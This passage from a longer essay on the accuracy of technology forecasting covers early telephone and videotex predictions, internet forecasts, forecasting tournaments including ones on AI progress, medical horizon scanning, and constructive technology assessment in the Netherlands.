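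Pool separated predictions about how people would use the telephone from predictions about how society would change as a result. He also looked at who made each prediction and how they reasoned. Book and Frontani report that he could not fully explain what set good forecasters apart, but that the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and its market together, which few forecasters did. The market matters for second-order effects because they depend on who has a telephone. If only the rich can afford one, it may change how they order groceries, but a telephone in every farmhouse can change how isolated farmers are.

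Considering the market did not guarantee an accurate forecast. Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, remarked in 1878 that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He compared the telephone with the labour available that year and seems not to have considered that telephones would improve and errand boys would find better work.

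Elon University's history of the telephone, which draws on Pool's book, lists many of the social effects people expected. They thought the telephone would let people move out of cities and work more flexibly, take business from the post, help doctors and the police, relieve loneliness, spoil the art of writing and expose private conversations. Most of these things happened to some extent, but the grander hopes did not come true. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, predicted that a world telephone system would require a common language and join all people in one brotherhood. In 1891 he had correctly named wireless telephony as an interesting possibility. His record fits Wise's finding that people predict technology better than its effects.

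Some forecasts came from people who knew little about the subject. Journalists and reformers predicted that the telephone would defeat crime, but telephone developers and law enforcement experts made no such prediction. Pool was more troubled that historians and social scientists had produced very few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects, even though this was their field.

The forecasts also contradicted one another. Rayman recounts that some people thought the telephone would give a repressive government a line into every home, while others thought it would let Americans criticise the government more freely. Some feared eavesdroppers, and others feared it would help people hide their affairs. When forecasters predict both an outcome and its opposite, somebody is bound to be right and their combined hit rate will look impressive, but a legislator in 1880 would still not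 have known which forecast to act on. A citizen panel that lists every hope and fear has the same problem.

A century later, scholars still disagreed about which effects the telephone had had. Claude Fischer of the University of California studied how Americans had used it and concluded in *America Calling* (1992) that nobody could prove any of the supposed effects. In his view, people used it to pursue the lives they already led, only more vigorously. Pool had written that "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction", in a passage quoted in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Daddario had pointed out the same difficulty in 1967. Suburbs grew as telephones spread, but trams and cars were spreading too, so one reviewer could credit a forecast that the telephone would draw people out of the cities while another refused to score it.

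Many early forecasters also expected the telephone to become a broadcasting medium. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary, which offered news, stock prices, concerts and plays and eventually had more than six thousand subscribers. Radio later made such services obsolete. People who had imagined households listening to distant concerts were right that this would become a habit, but households did it by radio rather than by telephone.

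### A failed technology whose effects came anyway

*Teletext and Videotex in the United States* (1982) was a technology assessment of two systems for bringing electronic information into the home. The US National Science Foundation commissioned it from the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to a television set. Videotex worked in both directions, so a household could also order goods or send messages.

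The institute's researchers looked for second-order effects, which they called "transformative effects." They gave the car as an example, since it had changed city design and even the layout of hospital emergency rooms. The New York Times described the study in a June 1982 story, which the electronic mailing list HUMAN-NETS Digest (1982) passed on.

The technology forecast failed. According to the Times, the researchers estimated that 40% of American households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, gives a similar figure for teletext, which close to 40% of households would be able to use by the early 1990s. Neither system caught on, mainly because both were slow and lacked common standards, according to Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world*. About a quarter of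 Americans were online in 1998, but they were using the internet, whose forerunner, ARPANET, had linked fewer than 300 host computers in 1982.

The forecasts of social effects did better. The table covers eleven that Pew, the Times and Walton picked out. "Right" means that the change became common in the United States roughly as described, and "partly right" means that an important part of the forecast was wrong.

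| Effect named in 1982 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| People who work with information do much of their work at home, outside fixed hours | Home working became common among office workers, above all from 2020 | Right |
| Systems carry information about a household's preferences and behaviour out of the home | Companies collect such data routinely | Right |
| Households receive news only on topics that interest them, and objectivity matters less | Personalised feeds and partisan outlets became common | Right |
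| Home banking makes branches less important and favours large national banks | Customers moved online, and banks closed branches and merged | Right |
| People form friendships electronically, by interest and skill rather than age and class | Online groups form around interests, but age and class still shape most friendships | Partly right |
| A profession of information brokers and gatekeepers decides what to release about politicians and companies | Information jobs multiplied, but software run by search and social media companies does much of the selecting | Partly right |
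| Shoppers at home control manufacturing through production on demand | Home shopping became ordinary, but factories still make most goods before anyone orders them | Partly right |
| The two-party system ends as voters support hundreds of slates | The same two parties still dominate | Wrong |
| Citizens settle routine questions by electronic referendum | Elected bodies still settle them | Wrong |
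| Older people earn money through electronic work at home, which revives the extended family | Electronic work had no such effect on most families | Wrong |
| Families take charge of electronic schooling, and children find their peers through networks more than at school | Most children still attend school and make friends there | Wrong |

Four of the eleven forecasts were fully right, a precision of 36%. Including the three that were partly right raises this to seven of eleven, or 64%, but another reviewer might judge those three differently. The marks also ignore timing. The forecasts described life in 1998, and almost all of them would be marked wrong if judged by that date, because few of the changes had gone far by then. Home working took more than twenty years longer.

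These eleven forecasts are also not a fair sample of a book-length study. Pew wrote its article to show how much the researchers had got right, and newspapers prefer striking claims. Neither 36% nor 64% is therefore a reliable estimate of the whole study's accuracy.

Still, the case complicates Wise's finding, because the researchers correctly forecast several effects despite being wrong about the machine. Those forecasts required only that information move cheaply in and out of the home, which the internet allowed as well as videotex would have. An assessor of AI might likewise misjudge which products will succeed but correctly foresee what happens once fluent text costs almost nothing.

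The successes and failures also differ in who had to act. A bank that closes branches saves money, and a company that records what customers do can sell more to them, so neither needs much persuading. Ending the two-party system would have required politicians to change the election rules they had won under. As Mokyr observed of inventions in general, people who expect to lose from a change often resist it. That suggests asking, at each step of an imagined chain of effects, who would have to act and what they would gain. But it is easy to find a pattern in eleven cases afterwards, and home working fits this one badly. Many employees wanted it and had the equipment for years before a pandemic made employers agree.

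The forecast about household data matters most for the larger question because the harm is diffuse. Each household loses a little privacy, and few could trace a loss to a particular company. In 1982, the researchers described this flow of household data and warned that the systems would create new dangers of manipulation for political or economic gain. They also called for continued monitoring of the consequences. Experts can therefore identify a diffuse harm decades before it becomes widespread, though in this case their warning did not stop companies from building businesses on personal data.

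Within days of the Times story, Lauren Weinstein, who was receiving three teletext magazines at home in a trial, explained on the mailing list why the technology might fail. Advertisers wanted more display than the screens could offer, so users would probably have to pay for a service that most trials had provided free. Many households would not want to tie up their only telephone line. Weinstein would probably have bought the service as an experimenter, but not as an average consumer. Weinstein added that charging could divide society into those who could afford access and those who could not.

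Constructive technology assessment is meant to draw this sort of practical knowledge from users, and Weinstein was right about adoption when the institute was wrong. But Weinstein was hardly a typical user, and it is easy to pick out one perceptive critic forty years later. In the same message, Weinstein also relayed a weaker argument, that many people read too poorly for a text service to succeed. And a policymaker who ignored the social effects of videotex because of doubts about the technology would have been mistaken, since many of those effects came about without it.

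In *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), the sociologist William Fielding Ogburn traced the likely consequences of aircraft in 21 areas of life, from religion to public administration. He predicted that aviation would slightly reduce the number of births, as Daniel Bell recounts in a passage reproduced in Caslon Analytics' *forecasting*. Families had put off having children to afford a car, so Ogburn expected some to do the same for an aeroplane. Aviation flourished, but families bought tickets instead of aircraft, so the expense that was supposed to lower the birth rate never arose. Reasoning from a familiar technology is sensible, and Croy recommends it, but Ogburn's analogy with cars wrongly assumed that families would own the aircraft.

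### Forecasts of the internet

The internet is closer to AI than the telephone or the aeroplane, and people recorded far more predictions about it. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* holds more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995, taken from nearly 500 publications. The database shows what people hoped and feared, but someone still has to check how often they were right.

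Book and Frontani gathered 244 predictions about the internet from 1993 to 1995, mostly from newspapers and magazines, and classified them with Pool's categories. Slightly more of them concerned uses of the technology, and slightly fewer concerned changes in society, than in Pool's collection of predictions about the telephone. Book and Frontani did not try to grade the predictions, because the wording of most made them "impossible to measure". For example, Nicholas Negroponte, a professor at MIT, had predicted that people would send out software agents to compile personalised electronic newspapers. Some people did, but he had not said how many would, so nobody can decide whether the prediction came true. The coders agreed with one another 89 to 100% of the time on how to classify the statements, so careless reading does not explain the difficulty.

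*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed answers to more definite questions. Between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center had asked experts whether they agreed with statements about life in 2020. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson revisited eight topics, most of them social effects, and judged many of the forecasts accurate. They chose the topics themselves and used no formal scoring, and the experts were volunteers rather than a random sample.

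On five of the eight topics, the majority was between 51% and 57%. For example, 56% of the experts doubted that the internet would greatly advance social tolerance by 2020, and later events mostly supported them. But with only two answers to choose from, random guessing would have been right nearly as often. The experts agreed much more strongly on two other topics, and those forecasts look doubtful. Some 81% thought the internet would make people more intelligent, but the evidence is mixed. Another forecast, shared by 72%, was that institutions would become much more efficient and responsive, but citizens and customers have conflicting views on whether they did.

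The wording was a problem here too, because one statement combined a forecast with a value judgement. The statement was that by 2020 few lines would divide professional from personal time, "and that's OK". An expert who foresaw the blurring but thought it harmful had no obvious way to answer. The 56% who agreed were accepting both parts, but the rest may have rejected only one.

The worst omission was the internet's effect on emotion, which the questions did not cover. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had defended the internet's effect on intelligence, said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" it. He thought that he and his colleagues had treated the internet as a tool for finding information and overlooked how much of it consisted of people interacting. The question may have encouraged this, since it came from a dispute in The Atlantic over whether Google was making people stupid and so directed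 experts to a worry that was already in print. Citizen panels run the same risk when the organisers set the agenda. If the organisers ask only about jobs and privacy, participants who could have spoken about loneliness may never raise it.

Forecasters can also get the direction of a change right but badly underestimate its size. In 2008, Christine Boese, a digital strategist who was pessimistic about tolerance, expected more polarised argument and more extremism. She later told Vogels and colleagues that she had not expected people to live in separate realities offline as well. A reviewer who checked only whether the predicted effects occurred would judge her forecast correct, but a government that had prepared for it would have prepared for too little.

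### Whose forecasts survive, and who marks them

Most of the forecasters in these studies were experts, or at least people whose predictions editors chose to publish. Book and Frontani point out that high school seniors may forecast as well as specialists but have no platform. They chose published predictions because these were the most likely to influence inventors. A switchboard operator's guess in 1900 about how the telephone would change courtship probably went unrecorded. The studies therefore can't show whether citizens notice effects that experts miss.

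Elon University's *Voices of the People* offers a partial remedy. It contains predictions that nearly a thousand members of the public submitted between 2004 and 2013, the same period in which the expert surveys about 2020 took place. Reviewers could score both groups' predictions on the same topics without knowing who made them. The members of the public were volunteers who had enjoyed the earlier database, so they were not typical citizens, but the comparison would still be relevant to Sclove's argument about knowledge from daily life.

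The forecasts that survive can also make forecasting look worse than it was, because people like to collect blunders. Caslon Analytics' list includes a forecast, attributed to the US General Accounting Office in 1981, that electronic mail would put two-thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. Readers can see that it was wrong because it gave a number and a date. A forecast of "major changes for postal workers" would not have made the list. Some famous blunders never happened. Caslon Analytics notes that the head of the US patent office did not announce in 1899 that everything had already been invented, and that the story of IBM's chairman expecting to sell only five computers comes from a misunderstanding. Albright avoided this kind of selection within his list by having all 100 entries assessed, though he chose a list that was already famous.

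Vague forecasts are easy to judge correct in hindsight. Elon University's history records predictions that the telephone would "change marketing and politics" and alter the way wars are fought. It is hard to imagine a communications technology for which these would be false. According to the same history, the hopes and fears about the telephone closely match what people later said about the internet. Book and Frontani trace one of these fears, that a new medium will weaken the mind, back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where the medium is writing, and also find it in early reactions to the printing press. A forecast that people repeat about every new medium will sometimes come true, but it gives little information about any particular one. Reviewers could ask whether the forecaster would have said the same of any other invention, and give credit only for the parts that are specific to the invention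 being assessed. Forecasting tournaments prevent part of the problem by fixing the wording and closing date in advance.

Wise and Albright also measured only precision, because they began with forecasts and checked which had come true. Their results can't show the hit rate, meaning the share of important effects that someone had predicted.

Wise, Pool and Albright did not examine the reports of the Office of Technology Assessment, so their results do not show how well the best-known assessment body foresaw indirect effects. Reviewers could check this, because Princeton University keeps all the office's reports online, as Oxford University Press' *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* notes. They would first have to separate forecasts from descriptions of current knowledge and find out what Congress had asked for in each case.

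## Scored tests of forecasts and early warnings

Many old forecasts were vague, so the organisers of a forecasting tournament write exact questions, record the answers and later compare them with what happened. Because all participants answer the same questions, the organisers can also compare experts with the public, and both with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

### Social scientists, the public and some simple rules

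*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams of social scientists forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American society. Three of these, life satisfaction, positive feeling and negative feeling, were estimated from the language of Twitter posts. Another three were support for Democrats, support for Republicans and political polarisation. The other six measured both stated opinions and automatic associations on three subjects: bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans and the association of careers with men.

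In the first tournament, 86 teams received the figures for January 2017 to March 2020 and predicted those for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Halfway through, the organisers supplied newer figures and held a second tournament, in which 120 teams predicted the remaining six months. Teams could use any method, including intuition.

The organisers scored each team by dividing its average error by the error a naive rule had made on the earlier data. The rule was to predict that each month would be the same as the one before. If life satisfaction had typically moved by 0.1 points a month and a team missed by 0.3 on average, the team scored 3. A score of 1 matches the rule, and lower scores are better. The scientists' average score was above 1 on nine of the twelve measures in the first tournament and on eight in the second.

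That comparison is harsh on the teams, because they were forecasting during a pandemic and the rule was tested on calmer years. The organisers therefore also applied three simple methods to the pandemic months: the historical average, a random walk from the latest figure, and a straight line through past data. The scientists beat all three on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second.

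In the first tournament, the organisers also put the questions to 802 US residents, who were recruited through an online survey platform and saw the same past figures. Overall, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public participants. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two measures of gender and careers, but not on the other eight measures.

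In the first tournament, errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, although people usually find the near future easier to predict. Many teams had stayed close to the last figures from before the pandemic, and several measures moved sharply away from those figures before gradually returning. Poor data does not explain the errors well, since party support was among the hardest measures to forecast but had the most reliable polls. A new technology can also make past figures a poor guide to future ones, and assessors most need forecasts when this happens.

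Scientists who used past data were significantly more accurate than the public, but those who worked only from theory or intuition were not. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams did better if a member had published on the subject or had competed in a forecasting tournament before, but a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. All of these characteristics together explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of measure did.

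One result bears on Guston and Sarewitz's proposal to monitor and correct. Among teams that entered both tournaments, newer data reduced the average error for the final six months from 2.54 to 1.99. But teams that revised their forecasts after seeing their own mistakes did no better than newcomers, so there is no sign that feedback on past errors helped.

### What equal scores imply for participation

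The Collaborative found that lay people judged most of these trends about as well as specialists did when both had the same figures. This removes one reason for excluding lay people from an assessment. Organisers of a citizen panel could therefore give participants historical data as well as expert testimony.

This result gives much weaker support to Sclove's claim that citizens see things experts miss. Neither the scientists nor the public reliably beat a straight-line projection, so they performed equally mainly because both had little foresight. They also tended to make the same mistakes, and their average forecasts overlapped on six of the twelve measures.

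A second group improves a forecast only if its errors differ from the first group's. Suppose the true figure will be 50 and the experts say 40. If the citizens also say 40, the average is still 40. If the citizens say 58, they are nearly as far off as the experts, but the average is 49.

Members of the public saw the same past figures as the scientists and filled in the same boxes, which left little room for the two groups to make different errors. A teacher who had noticed a change in how her pupils treated one another could express it only as a slightly higher or lower number. Respondents also worked alone, so the tournament did not test the kind of discussion held at a consensus conference.

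Equal scores are not guaranteed either. In a tournament on threats to humanity, members of the educated public did far worse than the specialists.

### What forecasters in 2022 got wrong about AI

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds.

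By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile.

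The results may differ from those of the pandemic tournaments because the questions were different. Most people have some sense of whether their country is becoming happier or more divided, but few know what it costs to make hydrogen with renewable electricity. The 802 residents also had three years of figures to work from. If this explanation is right, lay people can match experts on familiar social trends but will fall behind on technical ones.

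Individual participants, like the social scientists, failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules predict well. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

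The forecasters badly underestimated how well AI would perform. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved on three standard tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
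| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Specialist knowledge helped here, though not enough. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so these results don't show that forecasters should always expect faster progress. The domain experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they captured only 0.01 million.

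None of these tests covered forecasts of AI's effects on society. The AI questions that have been resolved were about benchmarks and other signs of technical progress, and Wise found that people predict inventions better than their effects. Readers also can't use these scores to decide whom to trust about the distant future, because participants who were accurate over three years did not lean toward any particular view of the risks by 2100.

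### Forecasts about companions, work and hiring

The institute has since asked more directly about society. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that began in June 2025, with 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship to rise from 6% at the time to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

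These questions are exact enough to score, but they only count users. If 15% of adults talk to an AI companion every day in 2030, that figure won't show whether they see their friends less often or whether lonely people were the first to sign up, so forecasters need a separate question about the second-order effect.

A question about recruitment comes closer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel predicted what share of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies would have a year's experience or less. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7%. The median expert expected it to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists attributed the fall to AI and others to the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would leave the cause in dispute, a problem Daddario warned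 about in 1967.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel also considered how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships, make difficult decisions and think creatively. These are second-order effects, and some would be diffuse harms. But there is no agreed measure of the ability to form relationships, and without one a reviewer in 2040 will have the same trouble that Book and Frontani had with predictions about the internet.

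Some of the panel's forecasts about what AI can do have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

A question about mathematics turned out similarly. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. According to Bazir, they put the chance at 20% by 2030. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.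 In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a comment that, a week earlier, forecasters had still expected this in 2035.

Forecasts of AI progress keep erring in the same direction, which is more troubling than a single surprise. Events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one such event does not prove the forecast wrong. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

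Such errors also disrupt the timing of a social assessment. If researchers plan baseline measurements for 2033 but the change comes in 2028, the measurements will be too late.

The companionship and working-hours forecasts can't be scored before 2030, and an earlier question on companions shows that they may not be scorable even then. In May 2021, eighteen months before the release of ChatGPT, MaxR (2021), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, posted a question about romantic AI companions before 2025. Other users made forecasts, but in February 2025 the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody received a score.

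Precisely worded forecast questions can also exclude relevant events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public. A forecaster who had foreseen that governments would soon start to withhold AI models would get no credit, even though the warning would have been useful to policymakers.

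### Early warnings about medical technology

Health services have had early-warning systems for decades to identify which new drugs and devices will need money, staff or rules. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) evaluated the main British system, the National Horizon Scanning Centre. They treated its predictions like medical test results and compared them with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

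The hit rate, or sensitivity, was 71%. Precision, or positive predictive value, was 14%, so about six of every seven warnings were about technologies that did not become important. Because the centre had judged a fixed set of technologies, Simpson and colleagues could also count those it had correctly left unflagged. Specificity, the share of unimportant technologies that the centre had not flagged, was 73%. Of the technologies it had not flagged, 98% stayed unimportant (the negative predictive value).

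These rates imply that only about 6% of the technologies became important. Applied to 1,000 technologies, they give the following picture.

| | Became important | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 254 | 295 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 688 | 705 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Dismissing every technology without looking at it would have been right 94% of the time, so the 98% is less impressive than it seems. Despite the low precision, a health service would find 41 of the 58 technologies that mattered by following up 295 instead of 1,000.

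These results rest on very few important technologies, so the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is wide. It runs from 36% to 92%, as it would if the centre had caught five out of seven. Simpson and colleagues add that expert opinion is an imperfect standard, and that the warnings may have reduced the impact of some technologies, since the main purpose of such a system is to control their spread. Some apparent false alarms may therefore have been useful, as with Carson's warning about DDT.

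ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical products, reached a much higher figure when it reviewed its own work. It compared 20 predictions it had published between 2007 and 2010 with its updated forecasts from 2013 and 2014. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that 15 of the 20, or 75%, were still sound. The predictions concerned four technologies, including robot-assisted surgery and a way of replacing heart valves through a blood vessel.

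ECRI's 75% and the British centre's 14% are not directly comparable. The British centre had to pick out a few important technologies from many unimportant ones, while ECRI was describing the prospects of four that had all reached routine care. ECRI also scored its own predictions, chose which ones to score, and used its later forecasts as the standard. Its researchers found that the errors were concentrated in two technologies whose circumstances changed quickly, and recommended frequent revision. That fits the pandemic tournaments, where newer data improved the forecasts.

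Both reviews examined how already identified technologies fared in health care. An assessor of AI has a harder task, because they must spot a change in people's behavior that may not have a name yet.

### How common are false alarms?

Even if six warnings in seven are false, the harm they do depends largely on whether they lead to needless regulation. Following up a warning about a heart valve takes some staff time, whereas banning a harmless product costs much more. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases of needless regulation.

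One study examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. It counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the US response to swine flu in 1976, and rules on saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

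About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers. For example, critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a US government programme concluded in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. For another third, the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest were alarms that no government had acted on, or cases in which a regulation had reduced one risk and raised another.

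Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their evidence supports a narrower claim, that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Their figure of four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate, because the 88 were complaints about regulation. Calculating a rate would require a list of all precautionary regulations, including the many that nobody complained about.

The definition also suits the study of regulation better than the study of warnings. Hansen and Tickner classed the false claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism as an unregulated alarm, so it is not among the four. Yet many parents refused the vaccine because of it. A citizen panel that endorsed the claim would have given a harmful warning even if no government had acted on it.

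The undecided third is a problem for scoring warnings about diffuse harms. Researchers had studied mobile phones and brain cancer for years, with a definite disease to count and medical records to search, but Hansen and Tickner still considered the question open. The effect of AI companions on friendship would probably take at least as long to settle.

### Someone has to think of the question

People can often forecast an outcome well once someone has asked about it. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Across the whole sample, events that forecasters gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time, and the same held for other probabilities. In some highly consequential areas, though, the forecasts were consistently too high or too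 low.

An assessment body could soon put thousands of questions to AI forecasting programs for less than it now costs to convene a few experts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A forecasting tournament can only score a question after somebody has imagined the effect, thought it worth asking about and found a measure that would settle it. With second-order effects, that is often the difficult part. A tournament in 2005 might have asked how many Americans would use social media in 2015, and someone could have answered perfectly without ever considering teenagers' sleep or the advertising income of local newspapers. Participants lose points for wrong answers but not for effects that no question mentions,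 so tournament scores can't measure what share of all the effects that occurred was forecast.

The need for measurement narrows the list further. The Forecasting Collaborative used only topics with at least three years of monthly data, and acknowledges that this restricted the social issues it could cover. Diffuse harms are the least likely to have such data. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider tournaments poorly suited to forecasting human extinction because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Forecasts of AI's effects on hiring or friendship face the same two difficulties, though the stakes are lower.

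Forecasting chains of effects also requires conditional questions, such as "If employers stop reading covering letters, will they fill more posts through personal contacts?" Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025. Even a correct answer may not show that the first change caused the second, because employers might stop reading letters during a recession, when they would have relied more on contacts anyway.

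If forecasting programs can supply the answers, citizens might contribute most by proposing questions. The tournaments did not test how well citizens do this, because the organisers wrote the questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does accept suggestions through an online form. If its organisers recorded who proposed each question, they could later check whether members of the public had raised important effects that the experts had not.

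## Constructive technology assessment in the Netherlands

Constructive technology assessment lets developers, users and other affected people raise their own questions, unlike a forecasting tournament. Dutch researchers developed the approach from the late 1980s because they thought earlier assessments had done little to fit technology and society together. Most of the evidence about it concerns how workshops affected participants, with very little on whether they foresaw anything.

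### Social effects as design criteria

Schot complains that companies consult their customers too narrowly. For example, a car maker invites drivers to try its latest model and fill in a questionnaire about comfort, speed and acceleration, and the drivers appear to want more of all three. The questionnaire gives no one a way to answer that they would rather live within walking distance of work.

A constructive assessment starts by identifying the people involved. Schot distinguishes those who invest in a technology and build it, those who will live with its effects, and those who regulate it. He adds a "meta-actor", such as a government agency or an assessment office, which brings the others together. The organisers also look at the technical choices engineers have already made, because early solutions tend to influence later ones.

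Schot and Rip identify three general strategies for influencing a technology. The first is technology forcing, in which a government might, for example, require cars to emit less than any current engine can manage and leave engineers to find a way. The second is strategic niche management, in which organisers shield a new technology from full competition for a time so that people can try it on a small scale. The third is to create "loci for alignment", occasions on which the parties meet and adjust their plans to one another.

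Small trials help reveal second-order effects because people can respond in ways that nobody had imagined. Suppose twenty employers agree to accept machine-written covering letters for six months while the developer of the writing assistant follows what happens. If managers start calling former colleagues for recommendations, the developer will hear about it within weeks. The developer might then add a feature that shows which parts of a letter the applicant wrote, making the preservation of the letter's value to employers a design criterion alongside speed and fluency.

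However, some effects, including many diffuse harms, appear only when almost everyone uses a technology. While few job applicants have an AI assistant, employers can still learn something about an applicant from a fluent letter, so a small trial could go well without showing what would happen once almost all applicants had one.

Dialogue also fails if key people are missing. In 1995, residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic congestion and came up with several feasible traffic systems. The engineers who designed the real system did not attend. Schot thinks such an exercise loses its essential purpose without contact between residents and engineers, however good the residents' ideas are.

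Schot judges constructive assessment by whether participants anticipate social effects, learn from one another, and treat technical and social design as one process, which he calls reflexivity. These criteria all describe the design process, and he assumes that a better process will eventually produce technologies with fewer adverse effects. An outsider would most like to see that assumption tested.

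Constructive technology assessment had few full-scale applications on which it could be tested. Schot discusses three Dutch cases. An assessment institution introduced the idea but later stopped playing a prominent role in promoting it. A programme for sustainable technology planned to make constructive assessment an integral part of its work but used it only in very limited areas. Planners redesigning the infrastructure of Rotterdam harbour followed many of its principles without using the name.

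### Scenarios for technologies that barely exist

Nanotechnology posed a further difficulty in the early 2000s because there were few products to try. Assessors therefore began looking for choices that were already becoming hard to reverse and asking where those might lead.

Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, calls such choices "emerging irreversibilities". He looked for them in lab-on-a-chip technology, which moves tiny amounts of fluid through channels on a chip so that a small device could do tests that normally require a laboratory. Biologists who worked with living cells often made their chips from polymers, and companies later began to produce polymer chips too. If people keep repeating a choice like this, eventually nobody has to justify it. Van Merkerk concluded that the preference for polymers had started to settle but that people could still reverse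 it, and that the field as a whole remained open after more than fifteen years of development.

The next step is to write socio-technical scenarios, which are stories about how a technology and society could develop together. The writer begins with an existing pattern and works out how each party would respond to it, and how the others would then react. For example, family doctors might get a chip that detects a protein released during a heart attack. Hospitals would then see fewer people with harmless chest pain, and their laboratories would lose work. Insurers might decide to pay for the chip only in places far from a hospital.

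Workshop participants can discuss a story like that in detail. An insurer can say whether it would refuse to pay, and a doctor can say whether patients would trust the result. Unlike the NanoFutures team, writers of socio-technical scenarios fill in the social consequences before the workshop. This ensures that participants discuss indirect effects, but they may consider only the ones the writer thought of.

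Van Merkerk tried to avoid this by having each participant construct their own scenario. He then compared the scenarios to see what role people expected others to play in testing patients at the bedside or in the doctor's surgery. Health insurers could play an important part in whether such tests spread, but hardly anyone else had given them a role. A developer who overlooks insurers will probably misjudge who gets the technology, and therefore who will feel its indirect effects.

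### Four workshops on lab-on-a-chip technology

Van Merkerk tested his method in the Netherlands between May 2005 and February 2006. The journal version, *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies* (van Merkerk and Smits, 2008), presents the method as a way to bypass the Collingridge dilemma.

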